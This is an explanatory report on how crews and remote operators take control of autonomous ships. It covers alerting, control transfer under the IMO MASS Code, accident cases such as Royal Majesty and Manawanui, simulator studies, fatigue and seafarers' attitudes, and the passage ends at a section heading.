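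None of the captains mentioned fire when asked for the most frequent reasons for calls, but it came up when they had to name their most stressful call. Designers deciding when a ship should call for help could therefore easily leave out rare, dangerous situations if they ask experienced officers only about typical calls.

All of these numbers are recollections from a small group of volunteers. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a desk doesn't have to make. But the captains were already aboard and usually had an officer to brief them, so a remote operator won't necessarily be faster. The estimates are useful for checking whether a time budget is plausible. For example, whoever approves a design should question a budget of two minutes for an officer resting in a cabin.

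### What the alert should tell the operator

A good display can shorten the longest step, understanding the situation. Porathe sketches a screen that appears with the alarm and contains only what the operator needs to catch up. In his example, an icon shows the view from the bridge of another ship on the port bow that should give way. A short text names the COLREGs rule that applies and the action the software recommends. Other symbols show the weather, the visibility and whether it is dark. A shrinking pie chart shows how long remains before the ship carries out the manoeuvre by itself, and the operator can click on an alternative before then.

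The screen works only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly, as Porathe acknowledges. In the earlier example of the divers' flag, the screen would show an ordinary anchored boat and a recommendation to pass it at the usual distance. A clear display with no sign of uncertainty could then make the operator less likely to look at the camera picture. The design is also a sketch, and Porathe's paper reports no test of whether it makes operators faster.

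Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code sets out principles for alerts. If practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, and the alert should help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. Sound should guide people to the display for the function that raised the alert. Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert, though other displays may show it. The master should have access to all alerts at any time.

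The cruise ship Viking Sky shows why an alert has to convey consequences. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the ship's four diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds of the crew acknowledging it. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the automation shut the generators down to protect them. The ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard and came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power. Porathe, writing before the final accident report, suspects that the crew didn't realise the alarms could be followed by a sudden shutdown. An alert that read "low oil: generators may stop in heavy seas" would have been more useful than repeated low-oil alarms.

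When one operator supervises several ships, a second alert can also arrive while the operator is still handling the first. Suppose the busy operator in the table finishes with the first ship after 4 minutes 10 seconds, and a second ship raised its alarm one minute after the first. The second alarm has then waited 3 minutes 10 seconds, and if it also had a four-minute budget, only 50 seconds remain. Under the Code, a workstation for several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass some of them to another workstation. Passing an alert on helps only if someone qualified is at the other workstation and isn't already dealing with another alert.

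### Who has control, and when

On a ship with both a crew and remote operators, an alert can reach two people who might both take control or might each expect the other to. In *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, Zhang, Mu and Wang (2025) reviewed autonomous-ship guidelines and surveyed experts to study how control should switch. "DoA2" is the second of IMO's older degrees of autonomy, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.

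The Code, adopted the following year, addresses part of this problem in chapter 18. It limits control to one place at a time and calls for the ship and the centres to be able to transfer and synchronise all the information the next operator needs. The ship must not lose control during the transfer, and the transfer should still work if the sending centre has failed or is dealing with an emergency. Designers therefore can't rely on the sending centre to approve every transfer. They need another way to establish that it has given up control, or the ship could have two operators when the centre recovers.

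The override rules in chapter 16 deal with a different need, taking control of navigation at once. The override device has to be independent of the navigation system because a button that relied on the same computer would fail if that computer froze.

Taking control is much faster than understanding the situation, however, and under the Code operators should be able to do both. Before remote operators assume responsibility for a watch, they should have enough time to build situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship. A similar provision applies to a master who takes command at a centre. In B ZERO's unexpected handover, the officer takes the watch first and gets most of the details afterwards. This order fits poorly with these provisions but better with the override rule. Designers may have no choice in an emergency, because an officer who waits for full awareness might take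 responsibility too late to turn the ship.

Paragraph 8.7.4 is the broadest provision on time. Under it, the "ample time" for taking over has to cover building situational awareness, assuming responsibility and exercising control. The Code also does not specify how early the alert should come when a critical system is "about to" leave its design domain. The time available for the handover depends on both "ample time" and "about to", and the Code does not give a figure for either.

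A single maximum response time would probably not work for every ship, because the right figure depends on where the officer is, how fast the ships are closing and how quickly the ship turns. Rodseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, points out that the car industry's levels of automation don't define exactly when the driver has to take over either, except at the highest level, where the driver never has to. But without a fixed number, each designer has to propose a maximum response time and each flag state has to judge whether it is realistic. The Code could at least have required designers to state the figure and show how they arrived at it.

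### Whether safety may depend on the person

Researchers disagree about how much a ship may rely on someone answering. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (2018) proposed "constrained autonomy", in which the software handles only the conditions within set limits and a person takes over outside them. Software is easier to build and test when it only has to handle a limited range of conditions. Hochgeschurz and colleagues add that the officer doesn't have to supervise the system while it stays within its limits, so boredom and fatigue are less of a problem. Ships already do something similar with unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds.

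The handover is weakest while the ship waits for the operator to take over. If the navigation system alerts the operator only after leaving its design domain, it has to keep navigating for several minutes in conditions it wasn't designed for. Designers can avoid this by making the system alert the operator earlier, which works for shallow water on the chart and often for a rising wind, but not for a boat that suddenly turns across the bow or a scene that the software recognises as unfamiliar only at close range.

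Porathe is stricter about the software's duty, writing that under no circumstances should automation "give up and hand the ship over to an unprepared operator". Data links will fail at times and some calls will go unanswered, so the automation must be able to find a solution by itself. Rodseth argues similarly in a slide presentation that people and automation can take turns, but that when automation is in control, "it has to be in control".

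Letting ships act alone also carries risk, because an automatic safety response can cause harm. Viking Sky's automation protected the generators but endangered the ship, when sheltered water was only about half an hour away. In November 2023 the cruise ship Spirit of Discovery ran into problems in a storm in the Bay of Biscay. The Nautical Institute's *Taking back control* reports that the ship veered sharply and stopped for a prolonged period as part of its safety response, and that about 100 people were hurt. Neither ship was autonomous in the Code's sense, but designers of fallback states could also choose an action that suits the fault but not the surroundings.

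Porathe concludes from Viking Sky that people should normally stay in the loop and be able to stop an automatic action. He also accepts that the automation must sometimes act without them, and he calls the combination "a tricky issue". His countdown display is a practical compromise in which the ship carries out its planned manoeuvre unless the operator chooses another. But the operator can correct a bad plan only if the countdown gives them enough time to understand it. With a 90-second countdown, the busy operator in the earlier table would still be working out what was happening when the ship acted.

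If the ship has to avoid a collision on its own when nobody answers, the operator's deadline also depends on which fallback it uses. In the head-on example, the software could wait until one mile and then turn, which leaves the operator the full four minutes. Stopping would be much worse. The full 18,000-tonne ship from the earlier braking example would need almost eight minutes to stop from 15 knots. Even if it started braking at three miles, it would stop less than half a minute before the other ship reached it, still in that ship's path.

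The Code combines the two approaches but doesn't fully settle the dispute. It states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and concludes that people must always be able to take over. It also treats the fallback state as an additional layer of protection. But it defines the fallback response only as "actions and procedures", and doesn't specify whether software or a person must carry them out. A designer could therefore propose a fallback that begins with an officer running to the bridge, and the flag state would have to decide whether to accept it.

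For a ship with nobody aboard, a fallback that depends on a person should fail the review, because the data link may be down when the operator has to take over. Relying on a person is easier to defend when an officer is aboard, provided that the ship can stay safe for longer than the slowest plausible response. The captains' estimates suggest allowing at least ten minutes for that response if the officer may be away from the bridge. In the head-on example, the alarm would then have to sound at six miles instead of three.

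## How well people take control

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 and the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui in 2024, even though the officers who needed to take control were already on the bridge. Neither ship was autonomous, but on both, officers supervised automation that held a course or track, which is close to what a crew would do on many autonomous ships. Royal Majesty's officers didn't notice that anything was wrong, while Manawanui's crew noticed at once but misunderstood the cause.

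### Royal Majesty's lost signal

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed alone, and the autopilot steered by that estimate. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot. At 22:25 the next evening, it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the error went unnoticed for well over a day.

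The receiver gave a one-second warning chirp, like a wristwatch's, and from then on displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they hadn't seen them, although they apparently read positions off the same screen every hour. They relied on an autopilot alarm that sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the cable had failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The hourly positions on the paper chart contained the same error because the officers copied them from the GPS receiver.

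The officers had evidence that did not depend on the GPS. A second radio positioning system, Loran-C, was working, but NTSB concluded that they did not deliberately compare it with the GPS. The depth alarm was set to zero instead of the usual three metres, at which it might have sounded as long as 40 minutes before the grounding. That evening, the lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he also told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

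At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, saw on radar that Nantucket was less than ten miles away, and ordered a hard turn to starboard. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The crew took the controls quickly but noticed the problem too late, because they had become used to a system that had worked reliably for three and a half years.

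The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. He had stood watches alone after three weeks of on-the-job training. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line says he had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it in routine conditions, so he probably had very little experience of malfunctions. Remote operators who train only on normal voyages would have the same lack of experience.

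### Manawanui's autopilot

On 5 October 2024, Manawanui was surveying the seabed off Samoa. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, according to DCN's *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (2025). The crew tried to turn to starboard, but the ship kept going. It was still on autopilot, which held a course of 340 degrees until the ship grounded, according to the navy's final inquiry report, quoted in the NZ Herald.

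The crew of HMNZS Manawanui concluded that the controls for the thrusters (steerable propellers under the hull) had failed. Standard procedure for such a failure should have prompted them to check whether the ship was on autopilot, but nobody did, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*. All 75 people aboard survived, but the ship sank the next day.

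A ship moving at 6 knots covers half a mile in five minutes. The crew of the New Zealand Navy survey vessel needed more than ten minutes to regain control, and by then the ship was aground (The Maritime Executive, *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel*). They failed at the step of understanding the situation. Their wrong diagnosis made every later command useless, because they were moving thruster controls that had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The final inquiry found 12 contributing factors, including the training deficiencies reported in Schuler (2025), *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*.

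Designers could avoid this confusion by making any movement of the manual controls disengage the autopilot. That would fit the MASS Code's override rule, but someone who brushed against a joystick could then switch the automation off without noticing, leaving nobody steering the ship. Either way, the display has to make it obvious whether the software or a person is in control.

### Handovers and takeovers in a simulator

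Accident reports can't show how often people fail at each step, because they rarely include crews who took control in time. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2024) studied this in an experiment with 32 people acting as remote operators of simulated ships. Each participant dealt first with a handover and then with a takeover, for which they had to detect the critical event themselves. The researchers varied five factors.

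| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | With or without | Worse without |

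Five factors with two conditions each give 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison was between two groups of 16. A comparison of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more, enough for the average person in one group to do better than 84% of the other. Experienced navigators could therefore have a moderate advantage over gamers that the experiment missed. The result isn't a good reason for companies to recruit operators without sea experience, which the MASS Code's qualification rules wouldn't allow anyway.

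The same caution applies to monitoring time. The experiment makes it unlikely that 30 minutes of boredom ruins an operator's performance, but it can't rule out a substantial effect three hours into a four-hour watch.

The effects of the other three factors were probably fairly large, because smaller ones would have been hard to detect among so few people. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the safest conclusion is only that more ships, less time and no decision support make people worse at taking control. The two time limits were also short compared with the three minutes or so that captains say they need in an emergency. A ship at 12 knots travels about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 370 metres in 60. An operator who has to intervene within such a distance is correcting a last-minute failure, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well operators would take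 control with four minutes available.

The handover and the takeover are hard to compare because every participant did the handover first. By the takeover, they had some practice and knew that the automation could fail, which should have made the second event easier to notice.

### Intervening only when necessary

A supervisor can also do harm by taking control when the software is right. Researchers counted both kinds of error in another simulator experiment, based on real ferry traffic in Norway's Storfjord. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight scenarios, for a total of 56 runs. The officers stayed away from the bridge until the system called them. They then saw a chart with the original route and the system's proposed manoeuvre, and had one or two minutes before the ship carried it out. In some scenarios, the researchers had programmed the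 system to propose a dangerous or poor manoeuvre.

Three independent experts had assessed the proposed manoeuvres beforehand. The method calls for dropping any scenario on which the experts disagree about whether to intervene. The researchers then calculated two rates:

sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time / all runs that needed one

specificity = runs rightly left alone / all runs that needed no intervention

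An officer who always takes control has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither rate is enough alone. Four of the eight scenarios needed an intervention, judging by the totals. One officer took control in all four dangerous scenarios, but also in three of the other four, where the ship was handling the situation well. Another took control only twice, and so missed at least two of the four dangerous manoeuvres. Both had the same information and the same time to decide.

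Whether officers intervened appropriately depended as much on the scenario as on the officer. In one scenario, all seven officers correctly intervened. In another, five of the seven intervened unnecessarily. The system's plan was harder to interpret in that scenario because a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship when it should have kept its course under the COLREGs. Officers did well in simple encounters, where they could tell from the planned turn what the software had detected and which rule it was following. In complex traffic, they tended to take control when they couldn't work out the reason for a manoeuvre.

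If a system proposed 100 manoeuvres and two were dangerous, the first officer, at the rates in this experiment, would catch both and take control needlessly about 74 times. Each intervention would occupy the officer, and on a remote workstation it would keep them from attending to other ships. The second officer would leave most of the safe manoeuvres alone but could easily miss one of the dangerous ones. A company might not find out which kind of operator it had until a dangerous manoeuvre came up.

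The researchers chose a window of one to two minutes because traffic predictions become less accurate further ahead. Following the advice to warn operators as early as possible would give them more time but also produce more false alarms, particularly on a ferry route where the traffic changes every few minutes.

### Where operators look

A remote operator has to piece together the ship's situation from screens. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues tracked the eyes of three people as they supervised a simulated 16.5-metre ship. The ship followed its route automatically until the remote system broke down and the screen showing the view ahead failed. The researchers paused the simulation and interviewed the participant, who then had to steer the ship back to its route with a joystick. A second breakdown later ended the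 test.

The three participants looked in very different places. Until the ship was back on its route, one looked almost equally at the view ahead (30%), the chart (34%) and the screen showing the ship's speed, heading and rudder angle (32%). The only licensed ship's officer among them looked at the view ahead 92% of the time and at the chart 3%. In the second part, all three looked at the chart more, and the officer's share rose to 12%. The breakdown had apparently made them want to know where they were in case the view disappeared again.

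People trained on a bridge naturally rely heavily on the view ahead, but this leaves them badly prepared if the cameras or the data link fail. When asked how to stay safe if the picture never came back, participants said they would centre the rudder and stop the ship. That would be a poor fallback for a large ship in a busy channel.

The experiment can't establish whether the participants understood the situation correctly. In the standard method, researchers stop a simulation at random moments and score the participant's answers about what is happening. Kawashima and colleagues stopped it at fixed points and asked what information the participants wanted and what they planned to do. The answers are more useful for improving the workstation, where information was scattered over three screens and the chart was too far from the operator's seat. It also did not show what was behind the ship,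 and the joystick gave so little physical feedback that it was hard to use.

In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships with a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. Limits of human perception were among the main difficulties, even though the researchers had assumed that each technical component was reliable. A display designed for an officer who can also look out of the window may leave out information the officer could get without a screen.

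### Displays that explain the manoeuvre

If officers intervene because they don't understand the software's plan, a display could show them the reason for it. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* tests "contrastive" explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. For example, a display might show that the ship will turn to starboard instead of slowing down because slowing would let a ferry pass too close. This answers the question a supervisor is likely to ask and is shorter than a full account of how the software compared every possible course.

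In the experiment in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants imagined supervising a collision-avoidance system. For each encounter, they watched a video of a map that showed the ships the system had detected, its planned action and the explanation. After a reminder that the situation was time-critical, they accepted or declined the manoeuvre on paper when they felt ready. This design tests whether an explanation helps a person judge a plan, but not whether the person would notice the problem or could steer the ship. The other ships always sailed in a straight line, so participants did not face the unpredictable traffic that confused officers in the Storfjord experiment.

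That earlier experiment gives a reason to measure operators' decisions as well as their opinions. The officers' ratings of how well they understood the system's reasoning had no clear connection with how often they made the right choice. They also didn't intervene noticeably more when they felt they understood less. With only seven officers, the experiment could easily have missed a connection. Even so, a company would learn little about whether a new display makes its operators safer by asking them whether they find it clear.

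Explanations also take attention. A person who reads 200 words a minute needs 18 seconds to read 60 words, which is almost all of the shorter time limit in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues and nearly a third of the longer one. The operator also has to compare the text with the chart and the camera picture. Participants in the harbour trial by Christensen and colleagues had the same difficulty with long text.

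One possible solution is to vary the amount of explanation. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. An operator with two urgent alerts would get a short message, and one with time to spare could get the full reasoning. The idea is sensible, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong. If the system mistook a confused operator for a busy one, it would withhold the explanation when the operator needed it. A simpler design would always show the short message and let the operator open the full reasoning.

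A clear display can mislead when its data is wrong. On the Royal Majesty, a detailed map showed the ship exactly on its track, and the second officer believed the map over his own lookouts.

### Fatigue by day and night

Li, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, tested six male navigation postgraduates in two four-hour sessions, each similar to a normal watch. One session ran from 8:00 to 12:00 and the other from 19:00 to 23:00. Each student controlled a simulated container ship from Yantian, a port in Shenzhen, along the coast and back. Every half hour they stopped for five minutes to rate their sleepiness and workload and take reaction tests.

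| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Workload score | 35.9 | 43.9 |
| Reaction to a sound | 475 ms | 536 ms |
| Reaction with a choice of responses | 489 ms | 533 ms |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in a simple visual reaction test was not. Sleepiness rose until about an hour and a half into the day session and two hours into the night one, then stayed level. Workload showed no clear trend over time. Reactions to sounds, which are relevant to alarms, became slower during the night session and faster during the day one.

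The delays are tiny. At night, participants took 61 milliseconds longer to react to a sound, and a ship at 12 knots moves less than 40 centimetres in that time. The delays would matter only if they were a sign that tired people also take longer over slower steps, such as reading a radar picture or choosing a manoeuvre, and the study did not time those steps.

The design probably understates fatigue in a real centre. The night session ended at 23:00, several hours before people are usually sleepiest. Walking to another room for a test every half hour breaks the monotony. The participants also had a ship to steer and an event to deal with every 30 minutes, whereas a supervisor may have nothing to do all night. However, six young men who alternate between a simulator and a questionnaire may not represent professional operators. The roughly 50 ratings per condition also came from the same six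 people, so they are much weaker evidence than ratings from 50 people.

The heart measurements are harder to interpret because the study's table and text conflict. The table gives an average of 81 beats a minute at night and 77 by day, but the text states that heart rates were higher by day. The intervals between beats are consistent with the table. A designer who wanted to detect tired operators from a wristband would need much better data.

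Having too little to do may be a bigger problem than tiredness. By his own account, the Royal Majesty's second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before the last one. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor monitors of automated systems, and found that the manufacturer's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the autopilot. Shorter shifts and better sleep wouldn't necessarily have helped this officer, who was rested but had stopped checking.

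Over months, operators who go long periods without intervening can also gradually lose the skills they need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": people keep their skills by using them, but operators of a reliable system use theirs only when something unusual has happened. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this loss of skill.

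### Participants who expect trouble

In the Storfjord experiment, the officers received an alert each time the ship entered a difficult situation, and half the scenarios needed an intervention. Participants in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues faced two critical events in quick succession, while a real operator might wait weeks for one. Someone who expects trouble watches more closely and is quicker to believe an alarm, so the times and success rates from these experiments are probably close to the best people can do.

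The problem is greatest for takeovers, because no alarm prompts the person. After a few weeks without an error, an operator has good reason to think that the next odd reading is harmless. Royal Majesty's chief officer picked up a buoy on radar roughly where and when he expected one, and could not identify it by sight because of glare. He assumed it was the right one, whereas a participant in a test would have suspected a trick. The buoy probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes.

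Forewarning matters less when comparing groups within an experiment. If participants who expect an emergency do worse with three ships than with one, the difference probably reflects the number of ships, because both groups were forewarned. Failures are also more informative than successes. If alert officers with an alarm and a chart do not intervene in a dangerous manoeuvre, unsuspecting officers at the end of a night shift are unlikely to do better.

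The five successful takeovers in the harbour trial by Christensen and colleagues are weak evidence that remote takeover is reliable, because five people would all succeed about one time in 20 even if the true failure rate were 45%. Christensen and colleagues used the trial to improve the design and interviewed the participants about awareness, workload and trust, and five people are reasonably sufficient for those purposes.

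Researchers compress events because waiting for them at a realistic rate would take too long. If one critical event occurred every 30 days, collecting 50 of them from one continuously staffed workstation would take more than four years. A company that already runs a remote operations centre could do better than a laboratory by inserting simulated events into ordinary shifts without telling the operators when, but it would have to ensure that the simulations never distracted anyone from a real emergency.

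### How many ships per operator

The number of ships per operator varies considerably across company plans and research scenarios. Norway's shore-based engineers look after three ships, and MUNIN planned for up to six per operator. Christensen and colleagues asked participants to imagine being captains responsible for ten ferries, although the participants took over only one real vessel. Man and Persson also expect that operators in remote centres for electric ferries may have to supervise several vessels at once.

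Research on road vehicles has not settled how many vehicles one person can supervise either. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports estimates from two to twelve. It attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed monitoring with intervening, since the result then depends on how long and how difficult the interventions are. In its own experiment, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburb without having to intervene. Ships usually leave more time to react than cars, but an intervention at sea can last much longer, so a limit for cars can't simply be applied to ships.

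A simple calculation shows why the length of interventions matters. Suppose each ship needs the operator once a day on average, at random times, and each call takes ten minutes. If there are *N* ships, the chance that another ship calls during those ten minutes is

1 − e^(−10(*N* − 1)/1440),

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

| Ships | Calls in 30 days | Chance of a second call during each | Overlaps in 30 days |
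|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 1.4% | about 1 |
| 6 | 180 | 3.4% | about 6 |
| 10 | 300 | 6.1% | about 18 |

Going from three ships to ten roughly triples the number of calls but produces about 15 times as many overlaps. If each call took 30 minutes, ten ships would produce about 51 overlaps a month. The formula assumes that the ships' calls are independent, but fog or a failed data link can affect several ships at once, so the real figures could be higher.

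The number of ships one operator can cover also depends on what the company expects the operator to do. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, from a passive one, who stays on standby until the system signals that it needs help. A passive operator can cover more ships, but takes control only when the system initiates a handover, and nobody is watching for boats the software misses.

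A backup operator has to keep checking every ship. At 20 seconds per ship, an operator watching three ships returns to each one after 40 seconds, and an operator watching ten returns after three minutes. A ship at 12 knots travels 0.6 nautical miles in those three minutes. Twenty seconds is also very little time to recognise a divers' flag or notice that a radar picture doesn't match the chart.

Giving each operator a single ship would prevent two ships from needing attention at once, but it would not prevent boredom, and it would remove much of the saving that makes remote operation attractive. A centre could instead vary the number of ships per operator during the voyage, as MUNIN planned. Veitch and colleagues found that performance was worse with three ships than with one, even in short sessions with participants who expected something to happen. A company that wants to assign ten ships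 to one operator should have to show how well that person performs with ten, including when two need attention at once.

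## What maritime crews think of the arrangement

Seafarers in recent surveys and interviews mostly accept software that helps them on the bridge, but many doubt that ships will be safe without people aboard. Some of their worries match what went wrong in the simulators. Others are about practical matters the experiments left out, such as who will repair the engine.

### Who took part in the studies

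*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers about an AI assistant that recommends how to avoid a collision. It recruited them through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

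Participants imagined they were a ship's master whose officer had called them late to an unclear close encounter. They looked at chart and AIS images and wrote down what they would do, then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. One scenario was a simple encounter, and the other added four more ships, a fishing boat and a buoy. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers, all of them correct, instead of using a working assistant.

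Participants tended to disagree with statements that the assistant was unreliable, deceptive or suspicious (median 2 on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree). They were neutral on statements expressing trust in it (median 3), and trust was about the same in both scenarios. They also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's decision. Their own decisions were mostly correct, so they had little reason to change them, and the survey doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong recommendation.

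Older and more experienced participants did not trust the assistant significantly less than the others. But each age group had only 10 to 19 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The 100 people who opened the survey but don't appear in the results may also have had different views.

A much larger Norwegian survey of 2,016 bridge officers forms part of the doctoral thesis *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), which also draws on observations and interviews on highly automated car ferries. The ferry officers generally trusted the automation they already had, especially when it sailed the ship as a good seafarer would. In the survey, officers strongly committed to their profession were particularly distrustful of future autonomous ships. The thesis suggests that they may fear that seamanship will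 lose its importance. They may also know more about what can go wrong, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

About half of these officers, 1,009 captains and mates, also wrote about safety in their own words. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sorted the answers into 12 topics. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) lists the topics with quotations, but not how many officers raised each one.

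*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) is the best source on remote operations centres that are already working. Man and Persson work for ABB, which supplies electrical and control systems for ships. They visited ferries and shore centres in the Nordic countries and drew on the views of 44 maritime professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical roles. They looked for recurring themes and did not count how many people held each view, so the study identifies problems but does not measure how common they are.

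### What crews welcome

Several participants in the Antwerp survey saw the assistant as an extra tool for understanding the traffic. Some thought it would give young officers confidence that they had chosen a safe manoeuvre. One pointed out that an officer could use the time saved to consider things the assistant had no data on. Participants also welcomed less work in routine situations.

Crews valued early warning of conflicts between ships in heavy traffic, but some doubted that the assistant could cope with several encounters in a row, where avoiding one ship may create a problem with the next. They were slightly more inclined to change their plans in the crowded scenario than in the simple one. In the simulator results reported by Veitch and colleagues, operators did worse without a decision support system, which supports the crews' wish for help.

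Being relieved of routine watches can leave a remote operator bored. An officer on the bridge can use a quiet half hour to study the chart or look out of the window, but an operator who has only the software's displays may have nothing useful to do.

Most of the enthusiasm for working ashore comes from organisations that promote it. North Sea Region's fact sheet *SEAFAR and the highly automated AVATAR-vessel* (2023) describes remote captains who work at most eight hours a day before a colleague takes over, and who can go home every day. It suggests that this could attract more women with children to the profession. Cyprus Shipping News' *Germany's first centre for remote-controlled inland navigation opened* (2024) reports a similar promise of a better work-life balance at the opening of a centre for river vessels in Duisburg, which has three workstations for remote skippers and one for a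 traffic controller.

Promoters say that operators who work ashore can go home after their shifts, and this is a plausible advantage. An officer at sea who stands two four-hour watches a day can't go home for the other sixteen hours. However, a ship that sails around the clock still needs someone on the night shift. The people Man and Persson interviewed were less enthusiastic than the promoters. Several preferred hands-on work with the ship to a room full of screens, and some experienced mariners resisted the change. There was also concern about long shifts spent sitting and watching screens.

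### Losing the feel of the ship

Engineers told Man and Persson that unusual sounds or smells on board, such as the smell of burning insulation, often reveal a fault before any measurement reaches its alarm limit. Navigators feel how the ship moves in the swell and judge other vessels by eye. A remote operator has to work all of this out from sensor data. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation, and its systems for navigation, power and communication all worked differently.

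In the eye-tracking experiment by Kawashima and colleagues, the one licensed officer relied almost entirely on the view ahead, which is consistent with this concern. Microphones and vibration sensors could restore some of what the operator loses, but designers would first have to find out which sounds and movements the crew uses.

The feel of a ship also includes local knowledge. One Norwegian officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above four metres if it wasn't following the "bad weather route" that crews use. The ship could be within its own wave limit and still be where nobody expects it. Designers can easily fix this by putting the route into the voyage plan, but only if someone has asked the officers about it.

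Operators who supervise several ships may also mistakenly apply what they know about one ship to another, which Man and Persson call the "carryover effect". For example, they may assume that the second ferry's battery is as full as the first one's. One company planned to have two navigators and an engineer supervise four to six vessels. At another centre, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet whenever a colleague is busy with one ship. Participants thought this might not work with more ships.

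### Being called too late

Crews on some ferries said automatic systems had switched modes during a critical approach without sounding an alarm, so the crew could only react afterwards. Too many alarms can have the same effect. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. Engineers on another described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once.

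In the earlier worked example, about 98% of the alarms from a monitor for unfamiliar scenes were false. If crews already find alarms hard to manage when half of them are real, they are unlikely to accept such a monitor.

An officer in the Norwegian survey complained that crews were getting lazy because they expected "an alarm on absolutely everything". The Royal Majesty's officers made this mistake by relying on an alarm that could not detect their error. Even a correct alarm can come too late, as captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed about three minutes in an emergency.

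Remote operators also depend on the data link. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits. Specialists in remote pilotage told them that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable during time-critical manoeuvres. A delay is especially awkward in docking, where the operator must see the result of each small correction before making the next.

### Fading skills and boredom

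Aalberg was surprised at how many officers worried most about their own skills. Norwegian SciTech News reports that they feared becoming mentally lazy from "just sitting there". Aalberg compares them to drivers used to satellite navigation and automatic gears who suddenly have to manage without them. Participants in the Antwerp survey similarly feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

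The loss of skill may be more serious among junior officers than among experienced captains. A captain who gets out of practice still remembers how to handle the ship and can refresh the skill in a simulator. A junior officer who has always followed an automated assistant has no such skill to refresh, and future masters and remote operators will come from this group.

Boredom is a particular risk on short ferry routes. A crossing may take only 10 to 30 minutes along the same track every time, and interviewees expected operators' minds to wander. The simulator experiments were too short to test this.

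The MASS Code calls for watchkeeping duties that "maintain operational attentiveness" but leaves the method to the company. A ferry company could have its crews sail some crossings by hand, for example three a day on a route with 30. Crews would practise in ordinary traffic, with the automation ready as a backup, but would still need a simulator to practise for storms or failures.

### Faults nobody aboard can repair

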